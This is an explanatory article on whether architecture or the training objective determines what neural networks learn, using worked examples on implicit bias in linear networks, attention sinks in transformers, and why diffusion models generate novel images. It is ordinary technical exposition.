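# When architecture rather than the training objective determines what a neural network learns

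## How the same loss can produce different behavior in different networks

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose a training objective, which is a number to reduce (a loss) or increase (a reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on it.

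Engineers also choose the architecture, which determines the operations that turn an input into an output, whatever values the weights take. Both the objective and the architecture affect how the trained network behaves. Their relative influence matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because several of its main methods change the objective but not the architecture.

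### Basic terms

A forward pass is one run of the network's computation from input to output. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, works out whether increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats.

Most networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. Without this curve, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Most language models use the transformer, an architecture that handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its central operation is attention, in which each token takes a weighted mix of information from other tokens. The softmax function sets the proportions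 by converting scores into positive fractions that add up to one.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Reward shaping adds terms to a reward, such as a small bonus for each step closer to a goal, to steer an agent toward wanted behavior.

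### Why a loss leaves the answer open

A loss usually scores outputs only on the training data. Infinitely many curves pass through any three points, and a loss that measures only the error at those points is zero for all of them. Similarly, a network with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples with many different functions. Training on trillions of tokens constrains a language model more on ordinary text, but it doesn't determine how the model behaves on inputs unlike anything in training.

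So something besides the fit to the data has to determine which function the network learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as the set of assumptions a learning algorithm uses to generalize from a limited set of examples. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without such assumptions would have no basis for choosing an answer on a new input. Architecture is one source of inductive bias, alongside the optimizer, any penalty terms in the loss, and the initial weights.

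### Two networks, one loss, two answers

Some networks are simple enough that mathematicians can work out exactly where training leads. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies linear networks, which have no activation function. A linear network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. For an input x = (x₁, x₂), the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the network predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The pair w = (w₁, w₂) therefore determines the network's output for every input.

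One of the two networks compared is dense, with every unit connected to every unit of the next layer through a separate weight. The other is convolutional and slides a shared set of weights along the input, wrapping around at the end, before a dense output layer. Both can produce any linear predictor w, so neither rules out an answer that the other allows. Both are trained with the same loss, exp(−m), where m is the label times the score.

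Suppose the only training point is x = (2, 1), with the label +1. Any w with 2w₁ + w₂ > 0 classifies it correctly, and making such a w longer brings the loss closer to zero without ever reaching it. The weights therefore keep growing as training continues, while the direction of w settles. We can compare directions by scaling each w so that the training point's score, 2w₁ + w₂, equals 1.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that the dense network, at any depth, tends to the w with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) among those that score the training points at 1 or more. This w gives the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the training data. The two-layer convolutional network tends to the w whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest L1 norm. Fourier coefficients describe a list of numbers as a mix of waves, and the L1 norm adds up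 their absolute sizes, so a small L1 norm usually means that w is made up of only a few waves.

With two inputs the arithmetic is short.

- For the dense network, the shortest w with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 points along the training point itself, which gives (2, 1)/5 = (0.4, 0.2).
- For the convolutional network there are only two waves, a flat one with coefficient (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and an alternating one with coefficient (w₁ − w₂)/√2. The training point has coefficients 3/√2 and 1/√2. A unit of the flat wave therefore adds three times as much score as a unit of the alternating wave, and the cheapest solution uses the flat wave alone: w = (1/3, 1/3).

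For the new point (1, −1.5), the dense network outputs 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.10 and the convolutional network outputs 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17. The two networks assign the point opposite labels even though they were trained on the same data with the same loss.

The networks behave differently because their structures pass corrections back to the weights differently. In the dense network, every correction to the first layer is a multiple of the training point, so what training adds to w points more and more closely along (2, 1) and eventually becomes much larger than the initial w. In the convolutional network, each wave has its own pair of weights, one per layer, and their product is the wave's coefficient in w. Each weight in a pair grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially, and the flat pair grows at three times the rate of the alternating pair. By the time the alternating pair has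 grown tenfold, the flat pair has grown about a thousandfold.

Gunasekar and colleagues also calculated the smallest sum of squared weights, across all layers, that each network needs to produce a given w. The two-layer dense network needs at least 0.89 for (0.4, 0.2) and 0.94 for (1/3, 1/3), while the convolutional network needs at least 1.13 and 0.94. The sum needed for each function depends on the architecture, and gradient descent on this kind of loss tends toward functions that need a smaller sum.

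The theorem applies when a linear classifier can separate the data, the filters are as wide as the input, and the network has a single output. It holds for almost all datasets and almost all initial weights, with suitably limited step sizes. Gunasekar and colleagues also assumed, without proof, that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge to a direction that separates the data, and that the gradients converge in direction too. For the convolutional network, they added a technical assumption about the phases of the Fourier coefficients. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) later removed the convergence assumptions for two layers and a single training point, which is the case above, and required only a condition on the relative size of the two layers' initial weights.

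Yun and colleagues also ran the experiment, using the mirror-image point (1, 2) and a squared-error loss with target 1. They started all the networks from the same w. With small initial weights, the dense network ended near (0.2, 0.4) and the convolutional one near (0.33, 0.33). A third architecture, in which each input has its own chain of weights, ended near (0, 0.5).

It is less clear how much of this shows up in training runs of realistic length, because the theorems describe what happens as training continues indefinitely, and a real run may stop well before then. In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) found that some of the limiting behavior of that third architecture appears only at training losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which no practical run reaches. When Yun and colleagues trained small classifiers for two million steps, to a loss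 of about 10⁻⁵, the result still depended a good deal on the initial weights.

### Changing the loss in the same example

Suppose an engineer wants a different answer from the convolutional network and replaces the exponential loss with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), a standard choice for classification. The two losses differ noticeably when m is near zero, but at m = 5 they are 0.00674 and 0.00672, and the gap keeps shrinking as m grows.

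With one training point, swapping one loss for another changes how fast the weights move along their path but not the path itself, at least for very small steps. This is because each weight update is the slope of the loss multiplied by a direction that depends only on the network and the data point. Training with squared error also follows this path until the score reaches its target and training stops, which is why Yun and colleagues could find the same solutions with it.

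This argument is not sufficient when there are many training points. Gunasekar and colleagues expected their result to extend to the logistic loss but did not prove it. Lyu and Li proved a related margin result for the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). It applies to networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Both linear networks meet this condition, as do many ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that layers often add to their sums).

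A different change to the loss, adding a small penalty on w, puts the minimum in the same direction for both networks. If the penalty is proportional to the L1 norm of the Fourier coefficients of w, the minimum of the penalized loss lies in the direction (1/3, 1/3). If it is on the L2 norm of w instead, the minimum lies in the direction (0.4, 0.2). The table gives the score of the new point (1, −1.5) in each case, with w scaled so that the training point scores 1.

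| Training objective | Dense network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss | +0.10 | −0.17 |
| Logistic loss | +0.10 | −0.17 |
| Exponential loss + small L2 penalty on w | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Exponential loss + small L1 penalty on Fourier coefficients | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Architecture and the training objective can therefore sometimes substitute for each other. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this for linear classifiers, showing that whenever unpenalized gradient descent converges to a direction, training with a vanishing L2 penalty converges to the same one. In the other direction, Yun and colleagues pointed out that a designer who wants a solution with few nonzero coefficients under a chosen transformation of the input can build that transformation into the network and rely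 on training to find such a solution.

I think architecture and objective are two ways of describing the same thing only when we can write the architecture's effect as an explicit penalty in the loss.

 

For the two-layer convolutional network, the penalty is a simple formula. With more layers it becomes non-convex, and finding its global minimum is intractable in general. Gunasekar and colleagues did not expect exactly the same bias in practical convolutional networks, which have narrow filters, parallel channels and activation functions. Without a formula for the bias in those networks, an engineer can't add it to the loss. The engineer would also have to know in advance which property to penalize.

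### What a network computes before any training

In the linear example, the bias comes from gradient descent acting on a particular structure. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) removed the effect of gradient descent by studying networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and displayed the outputs as a grayscale image, which is smooth if the function is simple and looks like television static if it is complex. They measured complexity by the typical frequency in a Fourier decomposition, the typical order in a polynomial decomposition, and how well the outputs compress. The three measures agreed closely.

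Virtually every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or layers were added. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised it. Layer width made no difference. An untrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also generated fairly simple, repetitive token sequences, and changing its activation function changed how simple they were.

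This bias also affects what networks learn during training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of integers by the remainder of their sum, using three versions of the task that differed in how rapidly the labels alternated. The ReLU network solved only the version with the slowest alternation. On the other two, it could fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new lists. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the activations.

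One check in *Neural Redshift*, by Teney and colleagues, comes close to directly separating the effect of the loss from that of the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that networks with random weights generalize well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result after replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error, but not after replacing the network with one they had built to have no bias toward any frequency. In a separate test, described in the supplement, they trained that unbiased network on 40% of the pixels of a photograph. It matched those pixels perfectly and produced what looked like noise everywhere else.

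Most of these experiments used small networks and toy data, and Teney and colleagues do not claim to refute the work on gradient descent's own biases. Their complexity scores also don't fully explain the results, since some activation functions failed on the remainder task even after tuning.

### The controlled comparison

To tell whether a property comes from the loss or the architecture, an experimenter has to vary each while holding the other fixed, and measure the same property each time. The table above is a small example of such a controlled comparison. Predictions by current AI models are a poor substitute for these experiments. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tests how well such models predict the outcomes of training runs. The leading models answered 85–87% of questions correctly when the candidates differed only in the optimizer, and 58–61% when they differed only in architecture. OpenAI's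 GPT-6 Astra answered 38% of the architecture questions correctly.

A comparison can turn up three kinds of result.

A **hard limit** is a property a network has because its architecture cannot compute the alternative with any weights. For example, both linear networks above give the point (−2, −1) exactly the negative of the score they give (2, 1), regardless of the loss, penalty or amount of data.

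A **preference**, such as the convolutional network's (1/3, 1/3), is a property that arises because training in this architecture tends to find one solution, although others are possible. To tell a preference from a hard limit, one has to show that weights for another solution exist. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) gives an example from the search for formulas that fit data, where some networks could represent the target formula but training did not reliably find it.

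An **interaction** is a property that appears only when a certain architecture is combined with a certain objective or dataset. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for better activation functions on standard image datasets. ReLU's bias toward simple functions suited classification, and the search found little improvement over it. When the network instead had to output the class number directly for the same images, under a squared-error loss, that bias hurt performance. The new activation functions were clearly better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions.

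### How such comparisons mislead

A finding that the loss does not matter covers only the losses that were tested. Someone who stopped after the first two rows of the table would conclude that the loss is irrelevant, but the next two rows show otherwise. Such a test can also miss losses that differ in ways other than a penalty. Ji and colleagues showed that losses with an exponential tail all lead a linear classifier to the maximum-margin direction on separable data, while losses that fall off more slowly, such as 1/(1 + m), can lead to a different direction. With an exponential tail, the points nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. With a slower tail, distant points keep some influence, and in their illustration a distant cluster moves the classifier away from the maximum-margin direction.

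Experiments often change the loss and the architecture together, or change something else at the same time. The image experiment of Teney, Jiang and colleagues does this to a small degree, because switching from classification to predicting a single number changes the network's output layer as well as its loss. In the formula-search study, each architecture used its own method of setting initial weights, so most of the comparisons are between combinations of architecture and initialization. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) compares two families of image networks, each at its own standard learning rate (the size of the gradient descent steps), and acknowledges that this does not isolate architecture. There may be no perfect fix, since a shared rate could suit one family better than the other.

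*ArchSpace* (2026), a framework for testing changes to language model architectures, compares each new design with a baseline using the same training data, tokenizer and validation data. It does this first at five computing budgets and then in longer runs with models of a billion weights.

The point at which training stops also matters. *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers* (2026) compares learning rules for electrical circuits that adjust themselves. After equal training time, the fastest rule appeared to generalize better than another rule. When each was stopped at the same training loss, the other rule generalized better, although the effect did not reappear in larger circuits.

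The last mistake is to measure a proxy instead of the behavior, and the training loss is the most tempting proxy because it is recorded in every run. *Adaptive Physics-Informed Neural Networks for the Blasius Boundary-Layer Problem* (2026) trained four networks of different sizes to solve an equation for fluid flow over a flat plate. The deepest network reached the lowest weighted loss, but ranking the networks by the friction at the plate's surface, the physical quantity of interest, gave a different order. Part of the reason is that the coefficients on the loss terms adapted during each run, so the four final losses were not on the same scale. For the deepest network, the raw error in the equation was about ten times its weighted loss.

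## Attention sinks: why language models attend to a meaningless first token

Trained language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token is only a start marker or an unimportant word. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in 2023. Researchers have since counted how many sinks form when they change the attention operation, other parts of the architecture, the loss, the data or the optimizer.

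### Why the attention has to go somewhere

Each attention layer runs several separate attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In a head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Multiplying the current token's query by another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. In the models discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

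Many attention heads are useful only occasionally. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the example of a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. When there is no apostrophe, the head's best output is roughly zero.

In a simplified example, an attention head is at the third token of a text, and the values of the three tokens are the single numbers 0, 4 and −1. None of the tokens is relevant, so the head's output should be close to zero.

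| Attention operation | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | −5, −5, −5 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | −5, −5, −5 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.02 |

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering all three scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. The head's output gets close to zero only if nearly all the weight goes to a token whose value is close to zero, and that token is the sink. A sigmoid converts each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1, so three low scores give three small weights and no sink is necessary.

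The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its internal representation doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's values in Meta's LLaMA3-8B were much smaller than those of other tokens, and that its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gave it high scores.

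Sinks usually appear together with massive activations, a few internal numbers far larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how these activations lead to sinks in a common transformer design. A few early feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, produce the huge numbers. Normalization then rescales the affected token to almost the same vector whatever the text. Its key therefore hardly varies, and attention heads can learn queries that match it. Sinks form differently in other models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that some models have sinks even though they lack one or another of the components that produce them in GPT-2.

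### Changing one part at a time

Gu and colleagues trained many versions of a small LLaMA-style model with 60 million parameters, not counting the weights that convert tokens to and from vectors. The model has ten layers of eight heads each, and they trained the default version on 5 billion tokens. To count sinks, they ran 100 passages of 64 tokens through the model and averaged, for each head, the attention from all tokens to the first token. A head counts as a sink if this average exceeds 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.07.

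By this measure, 18.18% of the default model's 80 heads, or about 15, are sinks. The table shows how that share differs in some of the other versions. The loss is the average next-token prediction error on text held out from training.

| Version | Sink heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Default: softmax, rotary position encoding | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| No position encoding | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Learned position encoding | 33.13% | 3.79 |
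| Sigmoid, weights divided by their sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, no normalization | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| No weight decay | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| Five times the default weight decay | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| A quarter of the learning rate, four times the steps | 6.29% | 3.67 |

Although the sink is always at the start, it doesn't require a position encoding, the part of the model that represents the order of tokens. Gu and colleagues tried six options, including no encoding at all. Sinks formed with all of them, and their share was never below the default's 18.18%. Sinks also still formed when the placement of layer normalization, the feed-forward activation function or the number of heads changed.

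Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, without normalization, nearly eliminated them. When the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they added up to one again, 30.24% of heads became sinks. This pair of results points to the sum-to-one rule as the cause, because both versions use a sigmoid and differ only in normalization. Gu and colleagues themselves conclude that sinks stem "at least partially" from it. (Unnormalized weights have no fixed total, so for those versions they divided the weights by their sum when counting sinks, but not in the model's own computation.)

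The result held in a larger model, with one billion parameters. Switching from softmax to the unnormalized sigmoid reduced the share of sink heads from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10.

### Training choices also change the number of sinks

The models in the lower rows of the table all keep softmax, but their results still differ considerably. Gu and colleagues treat weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as part of the loss. Raising it from zero to five times the default increased the share of sink heads from 15.20% to 41.08%. At fifty times the default, the sinks disappeared, along with most of the model's ability to predict text (its loss was 5.24).

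The learning rate matters too. The model trained at a quarter of the default rate for four times as many steps had about a third as many sinks as the default and a lower loss, so a softmax model can predict text just as well with far fewer sinks. When Gu and colleagues trained models for the usual number of steps but on only 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, fewer than 1% of heads became sinks. These models overfitted early, but the researchers concluded from the course of training that the shortage of data, not the overfitting, kept sinks from forming.

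Training data and loss also affect where the sink forms. Placing the same fixed token second or third in every training passage moved the sink to that position in about 69% of heads. In prefix language modeling, the tokens in an opening stretch of text can all attend to one another, and the loss includes only the predictions after that stretch. With a five-token prefix, a sink still formed, but it could be on any of the five tokens. This experiment changes both the loss and which tokens can attend to which, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

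Without the sum-to-one rule, weight decay and learning rate had almost no effect on the share of sink heads. Gu and colleagues trained unnormalized sigmoid models with weight decay from zero to ten times the default and learning rates from a quarter to two and a half times the default. The share stayed between 0.18% and 0.81%. At five times the default weight decay, the share was 41.08% with softmax and 0.18% with the sigmoid.

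Post-training made little difference to most of the released models they compared.

| Model | Sink heads, base version | Sink heads, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 98.85% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 92.88% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.69% | 90.94% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 88.34% |

Mistral's nine-point drop is the only sizable change. Instruction tuning doesn't score attention patterns, though, so this comparison doesn't show how post-training aimed at sinks would affect them.

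### A task that softmax cannot do without a sink

These experiments show that sinks form under softmax, but not whether softmax networks need them. Ran-Milo proved that a softmax network must form a sink to solve one simple task.

Each sequence in the task begins with a start marker. The other tokens carry random numbers, and one of them is also marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start marker, and it must output zero everywhere else. The theorem covers any network with a single softmax attention layer. If the network's worst error is small enough, with high probability it puts nearly all its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger.

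The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that at some position before or after the trigger, the network gives a noticeable weight to an ordinary token. The output there has to be almost zero. By looking at short sequences, Ran-Milo shows that the token's own contribution must then be almost zero, so its value must be too.
2. The tokens carry random numbers, so this must happen for a whole range of tokens. Two tokens in that range differ clearly in one of their numbers, yet both have values close to zero.
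3. Now put each of these two tokens directly before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the two tokens contribute almost nothing to the output. The trigger's own contribution always points in one fixed direction, so it cannot supply the difference. The network must get at least one of the averages wrong, which contradicts the small error.

The argument uses only two properties of softmax: the weights sum to at least some fixed positive amount, and adding a token never increases another token's weight. Sigmoid weights divided by their sum also have both properties, which is consistent with sinks returning in the experiment by Gu and colleagues.

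The theorem is weaker for networks with several attention layers. It guarantees a sink at some position in at least one layer, but does not determine which layer or position.

Ran-Milo also constructed a network that solves the task exactly with no attention on the start marker. It uses ReLU in place of softmax, so any score of zero or below gets a weight of zero. The remaining weights are scaled by the number of tokens so far rather than the sum of the scores. In experiments on 16-token sequences, trained single-layer softmax networks put almost all their attention on the start marker when there was no trigger, while ReLU networks put almost none there. Their accuracy was comparable. The same contrast appeared with two and four layers, although some heads in the four-layer softmax network had no sink.

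No choice of weights therefore lets a softmax layer do this task accurately without a sink. The theorem covers only networks made entirely of attention layers, and the task is artificial, though it closely resembles what the apostrophe head in Gemma does.

### Changing only the loss

The proof also suggests that a softmax network should not need a sink if the loss doesn't penalize irrelevant output at most positions, because its heads then have less need to output zero there.

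*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports training an eight-layer softmax network on the same data, once with each of two losses. One loss scored the prediction at every position, and the other scored only the answer to a final question. The first token received 31.6% of attention on average with the first loss and 4.9% with the second. In the layer with the strongest sink, the figures were 63.3% and 6.7%. The network retrieved the right answer about equally often (32.0% and 33.3%), so the sink was not helping retrieval.

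The share of attention was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% in the three runs with the first loss, and near 5% in every run with the second. Gu and colleagues report the share of heads instead, so their figures cannot be compared directly with these. Still, a sixfold drop in the average with the architecture fixed is hard to reconcile with the view that softmax alone causes sinks.

The evidence suggests that sinks form when the architecture forces attention weights to add up to one and the training objective penalizes heads for adding irrelevant information at many positions. Ordinary pretraining scores nearly every position, and none of the variations Gu and colleagues tried removed this penalty, which is probably why architecture looked so dominant in their experiments.

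Smaller changes to the loss can also affect sink formation. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that scoring the model's prediction at the start marker interferes with the sink. It proposes dropping that term from the loss to help the sink form, since the marker can absorb attention without harming the model's other representations.

### Giving heads another way to output nothing

Most architectural remedies let a head output almost nothing without relying on a real token.

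Key biases give each attention head an extra learned key whose value is fixed at zero. When Gu and colleagues added them to the 60-million-parameter model, 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. The model's loss was 3.72. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token, so a sink has to contribute almost nothing to the output.

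**Sink logits** add a learned constant to the denominator of softmax. The constant acts like an extra token with a value of zero. If the constant is e⁵ and the three scores in the earlier example are all zero, each real token gets a weight of 0.007 and the output is 0.02. An earlier version, softmax+1, adds 1 instead of a learned constant.

**Gated attention** keeps softmax but multiplies the head's output by a number between zero and one, which the model computes from the current token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested it in models with 15 billion parameters, and the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. When they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could not close, the share was 45.1%. This is good evidence that the ability to output nothing, rather than the gate's extra computation, removes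 the sink.

**Softpick** replaces the softmax formula. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define the weight for a score xᵢ as

max(e^xᵢ − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^xⱼ − 1|.

A negative score gets a weight of exactly zero but still adds to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than one.

Zuhri and colleagues compared several of these methods in models with 340 million parameters, using the same 0.3 threshold as Gu and colleagues. The runs lasted only 10,000 steps, but that was long enough for sinks to form in the softmax model.

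| Attention operation | Sink heads | Largest activation (absolute) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 270.5 |
| Softpick without negative scores in the denominator | 25.60% | 312.3 |
| Softmax+1 | 16.36% | 83.9 |
| Sink logit | 8.78% | 106.6 |
| Gated attention | 2.00% | 49.1 |
| Softpick | 0.00% | 59.1 |

The version in the second row can also give individual tokens a weight of zero, but its weights still add up to one whenever any score is positive, and most of the sinks remain.

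*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that two of these methods are in production models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention, and OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash use sink logits.

A sink logit moves unused attention to a phantom token but doesn't eliminate it. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b places 34% to 48% of its attention on the phantom token. In Wang's own models, the phantom token's share grew from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million. At least in this range, larger models apparently have more cases where a head should output nothing.

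Developers can also try to suppress the symptoms by changing the loss. Su and colleagues describe a penalty on extreme activations that reduced the largest ones from over 10,000 to below 20. This doesn't show that the sinks disappeared too, because activations can shrink while sinks remain. When Qiu and colleagues gated the values instead of the head's output, the average peak activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but 29.7% of attention still went to the first token. Ran-Milo suggests that penalizing attention to the start marker could lead a softmax model to form an equivalent sink elsewhere, but did not test this.

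### What removing sinks changes

Removing sinks hardly changes how well a model predicts text. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models had a loss 0.03 higher than the softmax models at one size and 0.03 lower at the other. Wang found that adding a sink logit lowered the loss by an average of 0.005 to 0.019, depending on model size. Gated attention helped somewhat more, reducing perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 6.03 to 5.76. However, the gate on the values reached 5.82 with much of the sink still in place, so most of that improvement probably doesn't come from removing the sink.

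Softpick is an exception at larger scale. Its training loss was 0.004 higher than softmax's at 340 million parameters, but 0.12 higher at 1.8 billion. Zuhri and colleagues suspect this is because too many heads stay switched off. At the end of training, about 21% of heads in the larger model output almost nothing on at least 95% of tokens.

These comparisons all involve models trained from the start with a different attention operation. A model already trained with softmax attention does depend on its sink. Xiao and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they dropped the sink tokens from the model's memory of earlier text.

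Removing sinks can also have practical benefits that don't appear in the loss. Massive activations make it harder to store and run a model with low-precision numbers, and Zuhri and colleagues found that softpick models with 340 million parameters lost less accuracy than softmax models when converted to low precision. Gated attention helped with long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 on a long-context test at that length, and the ordinary model scored 31.65. Before the extension, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens.

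Attention sinks are an internal pattern, which limits what they can show about the behavior of AI systems. Pretraining scores only a model's predictions, and models with and without sinks predict about equally well, so the loss barely favors either and the architecture can determine whether sinks form. Post-training, however, can directly score behavior such as whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. We can't infer from sinks whether architecture would still matter as much for that kind of behavior.

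## Image diffusion models: why they produce new images when their loss rewards copying

The loss of an image diffusion model clearly favors one result, unlike the pretraining loss in the case of attention sinks. A network that minimized the diffusion loss exactly would only reproduce its training images, but in practice these models generate new ones. Researchers have attributed this to the network's architecture, statistical patterns in the training images, and the length of training.

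### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise. To train one, developers add random noise of varying strength to training images. The network receives a noisy image and its noise level, and outputs an estimate of the clean image. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original, averaged over images and noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and moves it toward the network's estimate in small steps, lowering the noise level with each step.

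This training also teaches the network the score function, which is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image. It points in the direction in which the image becomes more probable most quickly. If z is the noisy image, σ the standard deviation of the noise and D(z) the best estimate of the clean image, the score is (D(z) − z)/σ². Many papers therefore call this training score matching.

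### Why the exact minimizer copies

Consider one noisy image z at one noise level. Any training image xᵢ could have produced it, but a distant one would have needed more noise, which is less likely. With Gaussian noise, the probability that z came from xᵢ is

wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − xⱼ‖²/2σ²),

where ‖z − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two images. The network can give only one output for z, and the output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible originals. The exact minimizer of the loss is therefore D(z) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, a weighted average of the training images.

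When the noise level σ is high, the weights are nearly equal and the average is a blur. As σ falls, the weight of the nearest training image grows without limit relative to the others. Eventually it has all the weight, and the process ends at that image.

Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. The formula simplifies to D(z) = tanh(z/σ²), an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1. The table starts from z = 0.6 at σ = 2. Each time the noise level halves, z moves halfway to the estimate D(z), and in the last step it moves all the way there.

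| Noise level σ | z | Weight on +1 | Estimate D(z) | z with the best linear denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1.00 | | | 0.23 |

With enough steps, any positive start ends at +1 and any negative start at −1.

The last column repeats the process with a denoiser that can only multiply z by a number. The best such denoiser is D(z) = z/(1 + σ²), and the process ends at 0.23, which is not in the training set. Its loss is higher, but no choice of weights would let a linear network do better, so the architecture forces the new output here. More generally, Levine and Weiss (2026) show in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that a linear denoiser generates samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the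 training data.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) distinguishes novelty, which requires that samples not be copies of the training data, from fidelity, which requires that they resemble the real data. Pure noise is novel and copies have fidelity, so a theory of diffusion models has to explain how they achieve both at once.

### The patch-mosaic theory

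Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the new images to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, meaning each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same weights at every position.

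They then worked out which denoiser has the lowest loss among all those with both properties. In the notation above, its estimate for the pixel at position x is

D(z)ₓ = Σₚ wₚ · c(p), with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖zₓ − p‖²/2σ²).

Here zₓ is the patch of the noisy image around x, p runs over every patch of the same size from anywhere in any training image, and c(p) is the pixel at the center of p. The denoiser compares a pixel's surroundings with every patch in the training set and averages the center pixels of those patches, giving the closest matches the most weight.

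This is the copying formula applied to each pixel separately. As the noise falls, each pixel's weights still concentrate on one training patch, but distant pixels can match patches from different images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, each pixel in the final image equals the center pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic. Locality and equivariance both contribute to this variety, because equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training images and locality alone would tie each patch to its original position.

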